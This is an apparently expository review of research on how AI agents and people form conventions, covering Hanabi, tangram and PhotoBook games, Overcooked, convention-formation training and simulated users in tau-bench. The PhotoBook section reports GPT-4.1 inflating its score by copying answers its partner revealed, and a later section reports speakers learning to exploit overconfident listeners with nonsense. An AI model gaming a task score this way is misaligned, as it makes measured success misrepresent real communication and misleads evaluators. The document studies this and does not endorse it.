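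### The convention gap in Hanabi

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, developed a way to check whether Hanabi players succeed more often than the literal content of their hints would predict. Each time someone plays a card, the researchers calculate the exact probability that it will not fit on the stacks, given the cards the player can see and what the hints have literally said. Over *N* plays, the convention gap is

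(Σ *p* − Σ *y*) / *N*,

where *p* is the literal failure probability of a play, and *y* is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. The gap is therefore the predicted failure rate minus the observed one, in percentage points.

Suppose a player knows from hints that one of their cards is red or blue and is not a 1, and no hints have narrowed down their other cards. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Across the partner's hand and the discard pile, the player can see a total of one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Each colour has two copies of the 2, 3 and 4, and one copy of the 5.

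| Possible card | Copies the player cannot see | Fits on a stack |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

The player could be holding any of eight cards, and five of them do not fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If plays like this actually fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

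Fukushima and his co-authors prove that the gap must average zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- the shuffle is fair;
- the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points to;
- the player acts only on the record of the game, without any outside information.

A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour meets the second condition, but a partner who looks for a playable card and hints at it does not, because the choice of card is itself a clue. When all three conditions hold, every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record is equally likely, so the literal probability is the true one. The researchers checked this by simulating about 2.06 million plays with partners that met the conditions, and found a gap of −0.01 points.

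They then measured the gap in 425 games between people on hanab.live, 2,035 games between a person and an AI agent, and 4,900 simulated games between rule-based agents. For games with an agent and a person, the table covers only the person's plays.

| | Two people | People with an AI partner | Two rule-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure rate | 31.4% | 39.1% | 8.0% |
| Observed failure rate | 5.3% | 22.7% | 8.6% |
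| Convention gap | +26.2 | +16.4 | −0.6 |
| Plays with no literal risk | 42.1% | 35.1% | 81.7% |
| Gap on the other plays | +45.2 | +25.2 | −3.5 |

If the human pairs had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, they would have failed on 15.6% of the same turns, three times as often as they did with the cards they chose. This suggests they were not just playing the safest card they held.

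The agents, by contrast, mostly played cards that could not fail. Four of the seven played only such cards, so their gap was exactly zero regardless of what their partners' hints might have implied. One of these four, IGGI, still averaged 17.0 points with a copy of itself, compared with 18.5 for the human pairs. An agent can therefore get a respectable self-play score in Hanabi without inferring anything from a hint beyond its literal meaning.

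### People with a literal partner

Hanabi games between people and AI agents suggest that a cautious, literal agent is not always a safe choice for a person, although it was in the pet game. The games come from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, which randomly assigned one of three agents, called Outer, Intentional and Full, to each game. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

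| AI partner | Predicted failure rate for the person's plays | Observed failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents but failed much more often with Outer. Fukushima and colleagues also found this difference when they compared the same person's games across agents. All 22 people who had played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, and 20 of 21 people had a larger gap with Intentional than with Outer. Whether the gap was larger with Full or Intentional depended on how the researchers weighted the games.

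People seem to have treated a hint as a suggestion to play even when Outer had not given it as one. Cards they played on the turn after a hint failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with each of the other two agents. In human pairs, cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22% of the time, far below the literal prediction of 69%. Across all three agents, such cards failed 84% of the time, more than the predicted 72%. One possible reason is that people were following conventions that the agents did not share.

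This would be hard to predict from tests between machines. Outer's hints are literally true, but people averaged only 2.9 points with it when a team that lost all its lives scored zero. A separately written agent of the same general design averaged 14.4 with a copy of itself. The comparison is rough because the two versions may behave differently, but the difference in scores is large.

### Agents with a gap of their own

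AI agents also show a convention gap. In games between copies of Off-Belief Learning agents, Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of +1.6 points for level 1 agents, which interpret hints almost literally. The gap rose to +12.4, +16.9, +19.9 and +21.7 points at levels 2 to 5. The level 5 agents played cards with three times as much literal risk as the level 1 agents, yet failed less than half as often.

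But level 1 agents score only about 3 points less in self-play than level 4 agents, so it is hard to tell from the score alone whether agents are playing literally or relying on conventions.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) examined whether the higher-level agents had learned the same conventions as people. Three-quarters of level 5's gap came from cards played immediately after a partner had hinted their colour. The literal risk of these plays was 41%, but under 1% failed. People also use this convention, and their gap for these plays was almost identical, at +40.9 points compared with +40.3 for level 5.

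People also hint at one card to get their partner to play another, a convention the agents seldom use. Players on hanab.live teach each other one such convention, called the finesse. When people responded to a colour hint by playing a card that no hint had ever touched, the literal failure probability was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Off-Belief Learning may be unable to produce such a convention, because its agents interpret each hint as if a fixed earlier policy had given it.

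A bigger gap did not always make an agent more like a person. In 11 of the 21 situations the researchers compared, people had a larger gap than agents at any level. In the other 10, the average difference between the human and agent gaps fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, and level 5 was not significantly closer to people than level 2 was. The human pattern was very similar in a second collection of games (a correlation of 0.97), but those games came from the same website and community.

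Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much level 5's score depends on the colour-hint rule. When they stopped both agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents made up for much of the loss by playing such cards a turn later. When the researchers banned plays of cards that the agents knew only by colour, the score fell by 5.8 points. These agents had no chance to learn another approach, so the true value of the convention could be lower.

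### What the gap does not measure

Level 5 agents scored 24.2 in these games, well above the human average of 18.5, but people had the larger gap, so the gap does not measure skill. It also does not measure how much information a hint conveys. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, its overall gap was only +0.1, because a gap of −19.5 on cards that no hint had touched cancelled out small positive gaps on the rest.

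A positive gap does not prove that two players share a convention, either. The gap will also be positive if one player hints at playable cards and the other tends to play the cards in the hint. In one simulation with a simple rule like this, the gap reached +15.5 points.

Most importantly for predicting success with people, the gap does not show whose convention a pair is using. The private code in which "red" meant "play your newest card" should also produce a large gap, because the partner succeeds with a card that the hint's literal meaning reveals little about. Fukushima and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the gap in games with human partners. Comparisons between the human pairs and the mixed pairs still need care, since the two groups came from different websites and populations.

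### Tangram descriptions that suit any partner

In a referential game, a director doesn't need a conceptual pact if the description is detailed enough for almost any matcher to use. The director might also repeat much of that description in later rounds, which would raise lexical overlap. So high overlap could mean either that two partners have settled on a description or that both would have used those words with anyone.

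In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang and colleagues devised a test to distinguish between these possibilities. They compared existing recordings of games played by 42 human pairs with games played by 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. Partners saw a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, and one described a target for the other to find. They swapped roles after each correct guess and lost points for wrong ones.

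The researchers then created "pseudo-pairs" by combining rounds from two pairs that had never met. The rounds involved the same figure at nearly the same point in each game and, where possible, had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Players in a pseudo-pair had practice describing the figure, but not with each other. If wording depended only on the figure, their words would match as well as those of real partners. They would match much less if each human pair had settled on its own name, such as "the batman" in one and "the man with his arms up" in another.

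The researchers measured this by counting the turns that contained an expression both partners used. They grouped close variants, such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", and ignored very common words.

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Words or word parts per turn | About 7 | About 59 |
| Change in length from first to second description of a piece | −47% | −4% |
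| Turns with a shared expression, real pairs | About 20% | 98% |
| Turns with a shared expression, pseudo-pairs | Near zero | 98% |

The odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times as high in real pairs of people as in pseudo-pairs, but for GPT-5 the difference was not statistically significant. The agents' high overlap therefore did not depend on having played together.

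This is strong evidence that high overlap alone does not show a pact, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 formed no pacts. With 59 words or word parts in a turn, at least one is almost certain to match, so a shared history cannot raise the overlap score any further. On a more sensitive measure, which counted how much shared material the partners produced in each round, real GPT-5 pairs reused somewhat more than pseudo-pairs in the middle of the game.

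The matching was also stricter for the agents. Their rounds had to involve exactly the same piece, while human rounds only had to involve the same outline, possibly in another colour or size. That could have lowered the overlap in human pseudo-pairs, although it would not explain why real human pairs used more and more shared expressions over time. The agents also had less opportunity to form pacts. Their sessions ended as soon as one of them revealed a hidden label, and they described each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Even so, people had already shortened their descriptions by almost half the second time they described a piece.

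### Whether AI pairs form real conventions

Jones and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about GPT-5. They argued that their AI pairs were building "genuine context-driven conventions", because the pairs' accuracy started low and rose to nearly 100%. If each description had been good enough for any matcher, the pairs should have done well from the start.

Differences between the games may explain much of this disagreement. The pieces in Wang and colleagues' game varied in colour and size, so a literal description could often identify one immediately. A typical GPT-5 description mentioned a "lime-green three-pronged crown". Jones and colleagues used human-like figures that are harder to distinguish in words, and gave GPT-5 a lower reasoning setting, so their pairs had more to gain from experience.

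Both findings could also be true of the same pair. GPT-5 might describe a figure in much the same way to every partner, whatever their history together, and its matcher might still need feedback to learn which figure the description refers to. Accuracy would then improve with experience, although another copy of GPT-5 that had already played with someone else might do just as well.

Researchers could test whether a pair's success depends on conventions by replacing the matcher partway through, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people. If an experienced copy from another pair could take over with no loss of accuracy, the original pair's success did not depend on an agreement between those two partners. The "humanlike" version of GPT-5 would be a particularly good candidate because words are less likely to match by accident in its short labels.

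The dispute is partly about terminology. Wang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both reserve "convention" for word meanings that a whole community shares, and call an agreement between two partners a pact. Jones and colleagues use "convention" for both. Under this looser definition, two copies of GPT-5 that reliably understand the same long description might have a convention, even if they never agreed on it.

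### High scores without common ground

*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, in a game called PhotoBook. Each player sees three photographs and talks with a partner to work out which ones they both have. For each of three models, the researchers ran 50 three-round games between copies of the model and compared them with recorded games between people.

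| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

They used four kinds of measure. Efficiency combined the figures in the table. Content alignment measured how well each description matched the photograph, as rated by a program. Lexical adaptation tracked how many new or changed words the players introduced as the game went on. Human-likeness compared the overall distribution of the models' language with that of people's language.

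GPT-4.1 scored highest of the three models but was the slowest to settle on stable wording. GPT-4o-mini scored lower but was closest to people overall. A closer match between description and photograph did not predict success either. People scored highest even though their descriptions matched the photographs least well, because they dropped visual details once they understood each other.

Some of GPT-4.1's success came from copying its partner's answers. Players marked each photograph as common or different, and the models sometimes revealed their answers during the conversation. Copying them gave the right answers whenever both players had the same correct sequence, such as common, different, common. The sequences matched in 37% of the rounds the researchers examined. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points out of 6 higher in those rounds than in others, while people scored less than 0.1 points higher.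 Warning the model not to reveal its answers reduced its advantage to 0.26 points.

These models are now old, and none of them played with people in the study. But copying would be a problem with newer models too if a game allowed it. If a human partner described the photographs without announcing any answers, the model couldn't score points by copying and would have to rely on the conversation.

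### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

In the examples so far, a pair's success can make it look better at forming conventions than it is. A pair's failure can also be misleading. Gessler and colleagues argue that agents in the original Overcooked game often fail with new partners because they face situations they never encountered in training, not because their conventions clash.

They illustrate the difference with a game about a cat and a dog. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. He can always tell from whether the number is odd or even, so the two don't need to agree on a convention.

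Agents trained in self-play nevertheless failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned how to respond only to the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. The self-play Bobs lacked only practice with the other bulbs, but their cross-play scores would look like evidence of private codes.

Gessler and colleagues then gave Overcooked agents practice in unfamiliar situations. They paired ten agents with one another, saved every tenth moment of the resulting games, and used these moments as starting points for further self-play. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself. The table compares these agents with ten others that trained by ordinary self-play for the same number of steps.

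| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | With extra situations: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared in Forced Coordination. These results support the argument that unfamiliar situations cause many of the failures. But Gessler and his co-authors overstate them when they describe the problem as nearly solved in every kitchen. The gap was still 71 points in Coordination Ring, down from 118, and 44 in Counter Circuit, down from 104. Agents in these two kitchens may still clash over which way to circulate.

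Besides broadening the agents' experience, the extra training may have encouraged them to settle on similar habits. Although they never trained together, all ten learned from a shared collection of moments that included traces of the others' habits. Designers working separately, as strict zero-shot coordination requires, would not have such a collection.

The argument fits some of the problems people have with these agents. Gessler and his co-authors played with several agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, where any cook can do every job, the agents got stuck if a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, while others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. Self-play agents had almost no trouble with one another in this kitchen, so the usual cross-play test would not have revealed the weakness.

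If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, training and testing with a wide variety of machine partners could reasonably substitute for human data. That would help explain why Fictitious Co-Play did well with people in Overcooked, but its success would then be weak evidence about tasks in which partners have to understand each other's signals.

### Kitchens that require communication

*OvercookedV2* adds such tasks. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and the recipe can change, so one cook may know what to make when the other doesn't. In some kitchens, a cook can press a button to reveal the recipe but loses points for doing so, much like removing the barrier in the pet game. In others, the partners have to work out a signal during the game, using only feedback on whether they delivered the right dish. In a third type, one cook has to show the other what to make by starting to cook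 it.

Gessler and colleagues tested the same two training methods in a simple and a more complex kitchen of each type. The table gives the results for the simple kitchens, where a wrong delivery can make the score negative.

| How partners can share the recipe | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | With extra situations: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button that loses points | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
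| Work out a signal from feedback | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Show it by cooking | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Practice in unfamiliar situations was no longer enough. The self-play agents used private signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter, and new partners responded by stopping work or repeatedly delivering the wrong dish. Practice in unfamiliar situations helped most when one cook could show the recipe by cooking it, perhaps because putting an onion in the pot is useful as well as informative. Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play did not solve the problem either, and neither averaged more than 62 points in cross-play in any of the six kitchens.

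Partners have no safe, literal option in the kitchens where they must work out a signal. Even Off-Belief Learning should struggle there, according to Gessler and his co-authors, because it has no literal fact to start from. A high cross-play score in such a kitchen would be better evidence that agents can form a convention with a new partner, as long as they had not all learned the same one in training. These experiments used only AI partners, so they do not show whether an agent that succeeded there could work out a signal with a person.

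## Whether convention forming learned with machines carries over to people

An agent that shares none of a person's conventions may still be good at forming new ones. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, found that people can take this ability from one partner to the next. Pairs of people played a colour-matching game that they could solve by settling on an arbitrary ranking of the colours. When experienced players joined newcomers, the new pairs formed a convention faster, which Mohan and Biro describe as passing on "know-how", but they did not adopt the experienced player's earlier convention, the "know-what".

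If agents could learn to form conventions with people by playing with other machines, developers could train them without recording how people coordinate. In a referential game, an agent needs to follow a partner's descriptions as they get shorter and shorten its own in a way the partner can follow.

### Learning from the person during the game

In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) built an agent that learned from each person as they played. It began as an image-captioning network trained on photographs with human-written captions. Like the CHAI model, it used this general knowledge of English as a starting point for learning how a particular partner used words.

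After each turn, the agent made six small updates to its network. These made the partner's message a more likely description of the target and a less likely description of the other photographs. A penalty, similar to the one in piKL, discouraged changes to how the agent would describe unrelated photographs. The agent also learned from the noun phrases inside each message, so if "two men are sitting on a bench" had worked, "two men" became a more likely description too.

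In the main experiment, 57 people described photographs to the agent, which had to pick each target from four similar pictures. Each picture was the target six times. The agent's accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the last, compared with 25% for guessing. Hawkins and colleagues then gave the same messages to a version of the agent that could not update, and its accuracy stayed only slightly above chance. The improvement therefore did not come only from people finding descriptions that the original network understood. However, the researchers did not test the version that could not update in live games, where people might have tried harder to help an agent that never improved.

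The agent also learned as a speaker, in games with 53 other people. It shortened its captions, for example from "a living room filled with lots of furniture" to "living room", and its listeners remained highly accurate. In simulations, the agent did not shorten its captions unless it learned from noun phrases. Simply penalising length cut off the ends of captions, so that "a group of people standing on a sandy beach" eventually became "a group".

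These results fit the view that conventions are made with each partner, because the agent improved by learning from its human partner. But the researchers designed the learning procedure, so the agent did not learn to adapt from machine partners. Language models also do not normally change their weights during a conversation, so they have to adapt using the record of what the partners have already said.

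### Following short messages without writing them

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models on this, using records of the 54 games between people that Hawkins and his co-authors had collected for comparison. When a model was the listener, it read the human speaker's original messages. If the pictures appeared only once, at the start, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus eventually reached 100% accuracy, about the same as human listeners.

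Without the record of earlier rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell slightly, from 87.5% on the first set of messages to 83.8% on the last, because the shorter messages were harder to understand out of context. However, the pictures kept the same labels throughout the easier version of the game, so a model could match a repeated phrase to a label without looking at the picture. When the labels changed every turn, GPT-4 improved only from 89% to 91%, which was not a significant difference.

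Without special instructions, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Gemini wrote longer messages as the game went on when they were the speakers. When told to shorten them, they often introduced new words, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. They became both brief and consistent only when the prompt told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and stop changing a description once it could get no shorter. Hua and Artzi doubted that such specific instructions would help outside this game. The much newer GPT-5.5 also used far more words in the basket game unless its prompt told it to be brief.

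No one played live with the models in this study. The recorded speakers could not react to a model's mistakes, and GPT-4 was the listener whenever a model was the speaker.

### Training on repeated mentions in television scripts

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) tried to teach models to shorten their descriptions without special instructions. They used a program to find places in 2,000 television scripts where characters mentioned the same thing more than once. In one script, Frasier first talks about co-hosting "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later says "see you at the parade".

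The researchers turned these places into pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. For a later mention, the preferred continuation was the short phrase from the script, and the rejected one repeated the full phrase. For a first mention, they reversed the preference, because a listener who has not heard of the parade needs the full phrase. This produced 11,106 pairs for later mentions and 10,135 for first mentions. The researchers also trained the models to write a special marker before mentioning anything again.

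For a continuation *y*, let *π*(*y*) be its probability under the model in training and *π*₀(*y*) its probability under the original model. The training computes

*r*(*y*) = *β* log[*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*)],

where *β* is a fixed scale. It then tries to maximise

*σ*(*r*(preferred)) − *σ*(*r*(rejected)),

where *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The objective therefore rewards the model for becoming more likely than before to write the preferred phrase and less likely to write the rejected one. It does not reward the model for being understood, and there is no listener in the training. Because the examples come from dialogue written by people, this is really a test of whether human data can teach convention forming.

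Hua and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, then tested them on two tasks. The first was a referential game with words instead of pictures. The speaker saw four everyday items, such as a dustpan and a laundry basket, and had to describe one without using any of the words on the cards. Each item was the target six times. Gemma's descriptions shortened by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Human speakers shortened theirs to 17.3 characters. Both models also became more consistent, and the listener's accuracy rose.

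In the second task, a model completed an answer to a question about an official document. The researchers chose 481 places where a human adviser had referred to something more briefly than before. GPT-4o judged which of two answers used shorter phrases for things already mentioned. The trained Gemma beat the original Gemma by 121 cases to 45, and the trained Llama beat the original Llama by 135 to 46. Most of the other cases were ties.

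The trained models had no human partners in either task. The listener in the word game was GPT-4o-mini, and the document task had no listener. People took part only as a comparison. Two hundred played as speakers with a model listener, and the researchers ran a pilot of 49 games between people. They excluded about a third of the 200 speakers for repeatedly changing their descriptions, perhaps after misunderstanding the instructions.

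Among the speakers who stayed consistent, results were similar with human and model listeners. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4o-mini could replace a human listener. But the pilot tested only descriptions written by people, so it does not show that people would understand the trained models' shortened descriptions as well as GPT-4o-mini did.

### Rewarding both success and brevity

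*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* provides a more direct test, because its speaker learned from games with a machine listener and then played with people. Both models were versions of Gemma. In the training games, the speaker described four pictures, each of which was the target five times.

On every turn, the speaker produced four descriptions, and the researchers recorded which picture the listener chose for each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description to every longer or unsuccessful one. Suppose "a red kite flying over a crowded beach" and "red kite over the beach" both work, but "kite" does not. The training teaches the speaker to prefer "red kite over the beach" to the other two. Rewarding only success would not distinguish between the two that work, and rewarding only brevity would favour "kite".

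The comparisons are always between descriptions for the same turn, so nothing directly rewards the speaker for using fewer words than before or for repeating earlier words. It can still learn to do both, because a short phrase is more likely to work once the listener has seen a longer version of it.

The researchers tested the trained speaker with people in 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Over the photograph games, its messages shortened by 41% and its success rate rose by about 15%. Over the tangram games, its messages shortened by 29% and its success rate rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people responded 52% faster to its descriptions of photographs and 35% faster to those of tangrams. The speaker usually kept words from its earlier messages, as people do.

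The researchers also trained versions without one of the rewards:

| What the training rewarded | Listeners in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success and brevity | People and models | Messages shortened and accuracy rose |
| Success only | People and models | Higher accuracy, but much longer messages that did not shorten |
| Brevity only | Models only | Short messages, but accuracy close to chance with photographs |

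On the last repetition, people responded more slowly to the success-only speaker than to the one trained for both success and brevity, although the success-only speaker's descriptions were more accurate. People never played with the brevity-only speaker, but its failure with a capable machine listener was a good reason to rule it out. The other two speakers showed similar trends with machine listeners and with people.

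This is good evidence that an agent can learn from machines how to shorten its messages for people, although it also learned from human data. Gemma had already learned English from human writing, and the researchers used captions written by people to show the speaker what a description should look like and to train the listener. For tangrams, they also adapted the models' vision using human descriptions. But they excluded examples of people shortening descriptions over repeated rounds, so the speaker had none to copy in this training.

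In the human test, the model always spoke and the person could respond only by choosing a picture, as Jones and colleagues point out. So the test does not show whether the model would accept a name the person gave a picture or ask about an unclear description. The game was also easier than the one GPT-5 played with its "humanlike" prompt, because it had four pictures to choose from instead of ten. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show whether training works better than prompting.

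### When machine training produces private meanings

Earlier research suggests that this kind of training may not always work with people. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), researchers trained speakers and listeners together. One speaker could choose only from captions already associated with the target picture, so its messages were always fluent and accurate, but people still identified the picture significantly less often than the listener trained with that speaker. The two agents had learned to attach a meaning to the choice of caption that people did not, which the researchers call pragmatic drift.

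A speaker can also learn to exploit a listener's mistakes. *Calibrate your listeners!* (2021) describes listener models that were overconfident about phrases unlike any in their training. Speakers trained with these models began to produce nonsense that the models accepted but new listeners could not understand. Training with a group of listener models, which was less overconfident as a whole, helped prevent this.

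The Gemma speaker probably avoided these problems partly because its listener did not learn alongside it. The listener had also learned from captions people had written, so a description that worked with it was likely to make sense to a person too. Training with varied partners may also help prevent these problems. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) trained agents in populations of machines, then tested them with people in 1,000 games with human listeners and 400 with human speakers. Of the methods compared, its own came closest to the performance of human pairs.

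### Making a new vocabulary together

The partners in all these experiments could start with English, but those in *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) were given an artificial language. Its words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", stood for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. At first, similar pictures did not have similar names. Players learned words for 15 pictures, then took turns naming pictures for a partner to identify from four options. They were free to change the words. Afterwards, each player named all 27 possible pictures, including 12 new ones.

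The researchers compared 15 human pairs, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B agents and 15 mixed pairs. They did not train Llama for the game. Its prompt listed the current words and whether the last attempt to communicate about each picture had succeeded. People had to rely on memory and could correctly reproduce only about 10% of the words before they started playing together.

Human pairs improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Llama pairs coordinated well from the first round but did not improve. Mixed pairs improved, but their success rate was about 66%, and they finished below both other groups. Anyone using the Llama pairs to predict how mixed pairs would do would therefore have overestimated their success and not expected them to improve.

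More encouragingly, the mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human pairs' languages than the Llama pairs' were on three measures. Llama pairs often used the same word for several pictures, so only 62% of their words were unique, compared with 84% for human pairs. The Llama pairs' words were also longer, and their word parts were less varied. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that Llama was more flexible than its human partners.

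Some resemblance is unsurprising, since a person produced half the messages in each mixed pair. Mixed pairs were also less successful than human pairs, despite their human-like vocabulary. Still, the result suggests that a model can move towards a person's way of naming things when neither partner has an established vocabulary.

### Which view the results support

The Gemma experiment supports a limited form of the proxy view. Machine partners were close enough to people to teach a useful skill, and they helped identify a reward that did not work. But this success depended on human language and a carefully chosen objective. A high score between machines would not have been enough, since the speaker trained only for success was more accurate than the one trained for both goals, yet people found its messages slower to use.

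The results also support the view that conventions are formed with each partner. The agent that Hawkins and his co-authors tested went from near chance to 93% accuracy only because it kept learning from the person. GPT-4 understood people's later messages better when it had a record of the earlier interaction. An agent can learn elsewhere how to form conventions, but it still has to form them with each person.

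None of these experiments shows that a speaker trained with machines keeps track of what each person knows. The Gemma speaker had one listener throughout each game, so it could have learned to shorten any description it had already used. Changing the human listener halfway through a game would test this. Human directors go back to longer descriptions for a newcomer, but nothing in the speaker's training encouraged it to do so.

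## Whether language models can stand in for human users in tests

Many AI agents now book flights, change orders or write software while talking to a user. Developers often test them with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, even though the agents are meant for people. User simulators do a similar job to the human proxies in Hanabi and Overcooked, but most follow written instructions instead of learning from records of human behaviour.

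### A simulated customer

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests customer-service agents this way. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, give a slightly adapted example. A customer wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available. Any refund should go to a gift card, and the customer wants to know the total.

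Only the simulated customer sees these instructions. The agent has the shop's rules and tools for searching and changing the shop's database. It has to find the order, learn what the customer wants, choose the right lamp, make the change and state the refund. A program then checks whether the final database exactly matches the one correct result and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. The agent passes only if both are true.

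The customer can therefore affect whether the agent passes. If the customer forgets to mention the gift card, the refund may go to the wrong place. A customer who gives every detail in the first message makes the agent's job easier.

### How closely simulators resemble people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to replace the simulated customers in all 165 tasks and talk to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

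To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, they averaged six scores from 0 to 100 in what they call the User-Sim Index. Four of the scores compare behaviour, using measures such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If that share is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the measure scores

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

OpenAI's GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, so it scores about 48 on this measure. The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with human customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that the two kinds of customer gave the agent afterwards. The table shows how closely the groups of people matched one another, then gives the results for three of the simulators.

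| What the score compares | Groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| How customers give information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
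| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, 76.0, far below the 92.7 for groups of people. But the index doesn't directly measure how well a simulator predicts an agent's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index of the simulators, yet the agent's success rates with it were as close to the human results as those of different human groups were to each other.

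The simulators were generally more polite, wordier and more cooperative than people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave just a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

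Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable, but worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human. The researchers attribute the lower scores to those models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

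Participants also often disagreed with the automatic check. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed. A simulator could therefore predict the pass rate accurately without predicting whether customers would be satisfied.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. Among OpenAI's models, though, newer ones tended to do better. Asking models to act more like people didn't reliably help either. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

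### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's score also depends on which simulator is used. They kept GPT-4o as the agent for all the shop tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The average success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two laboratories could report results almost 9 percentage points apart for the same agent.

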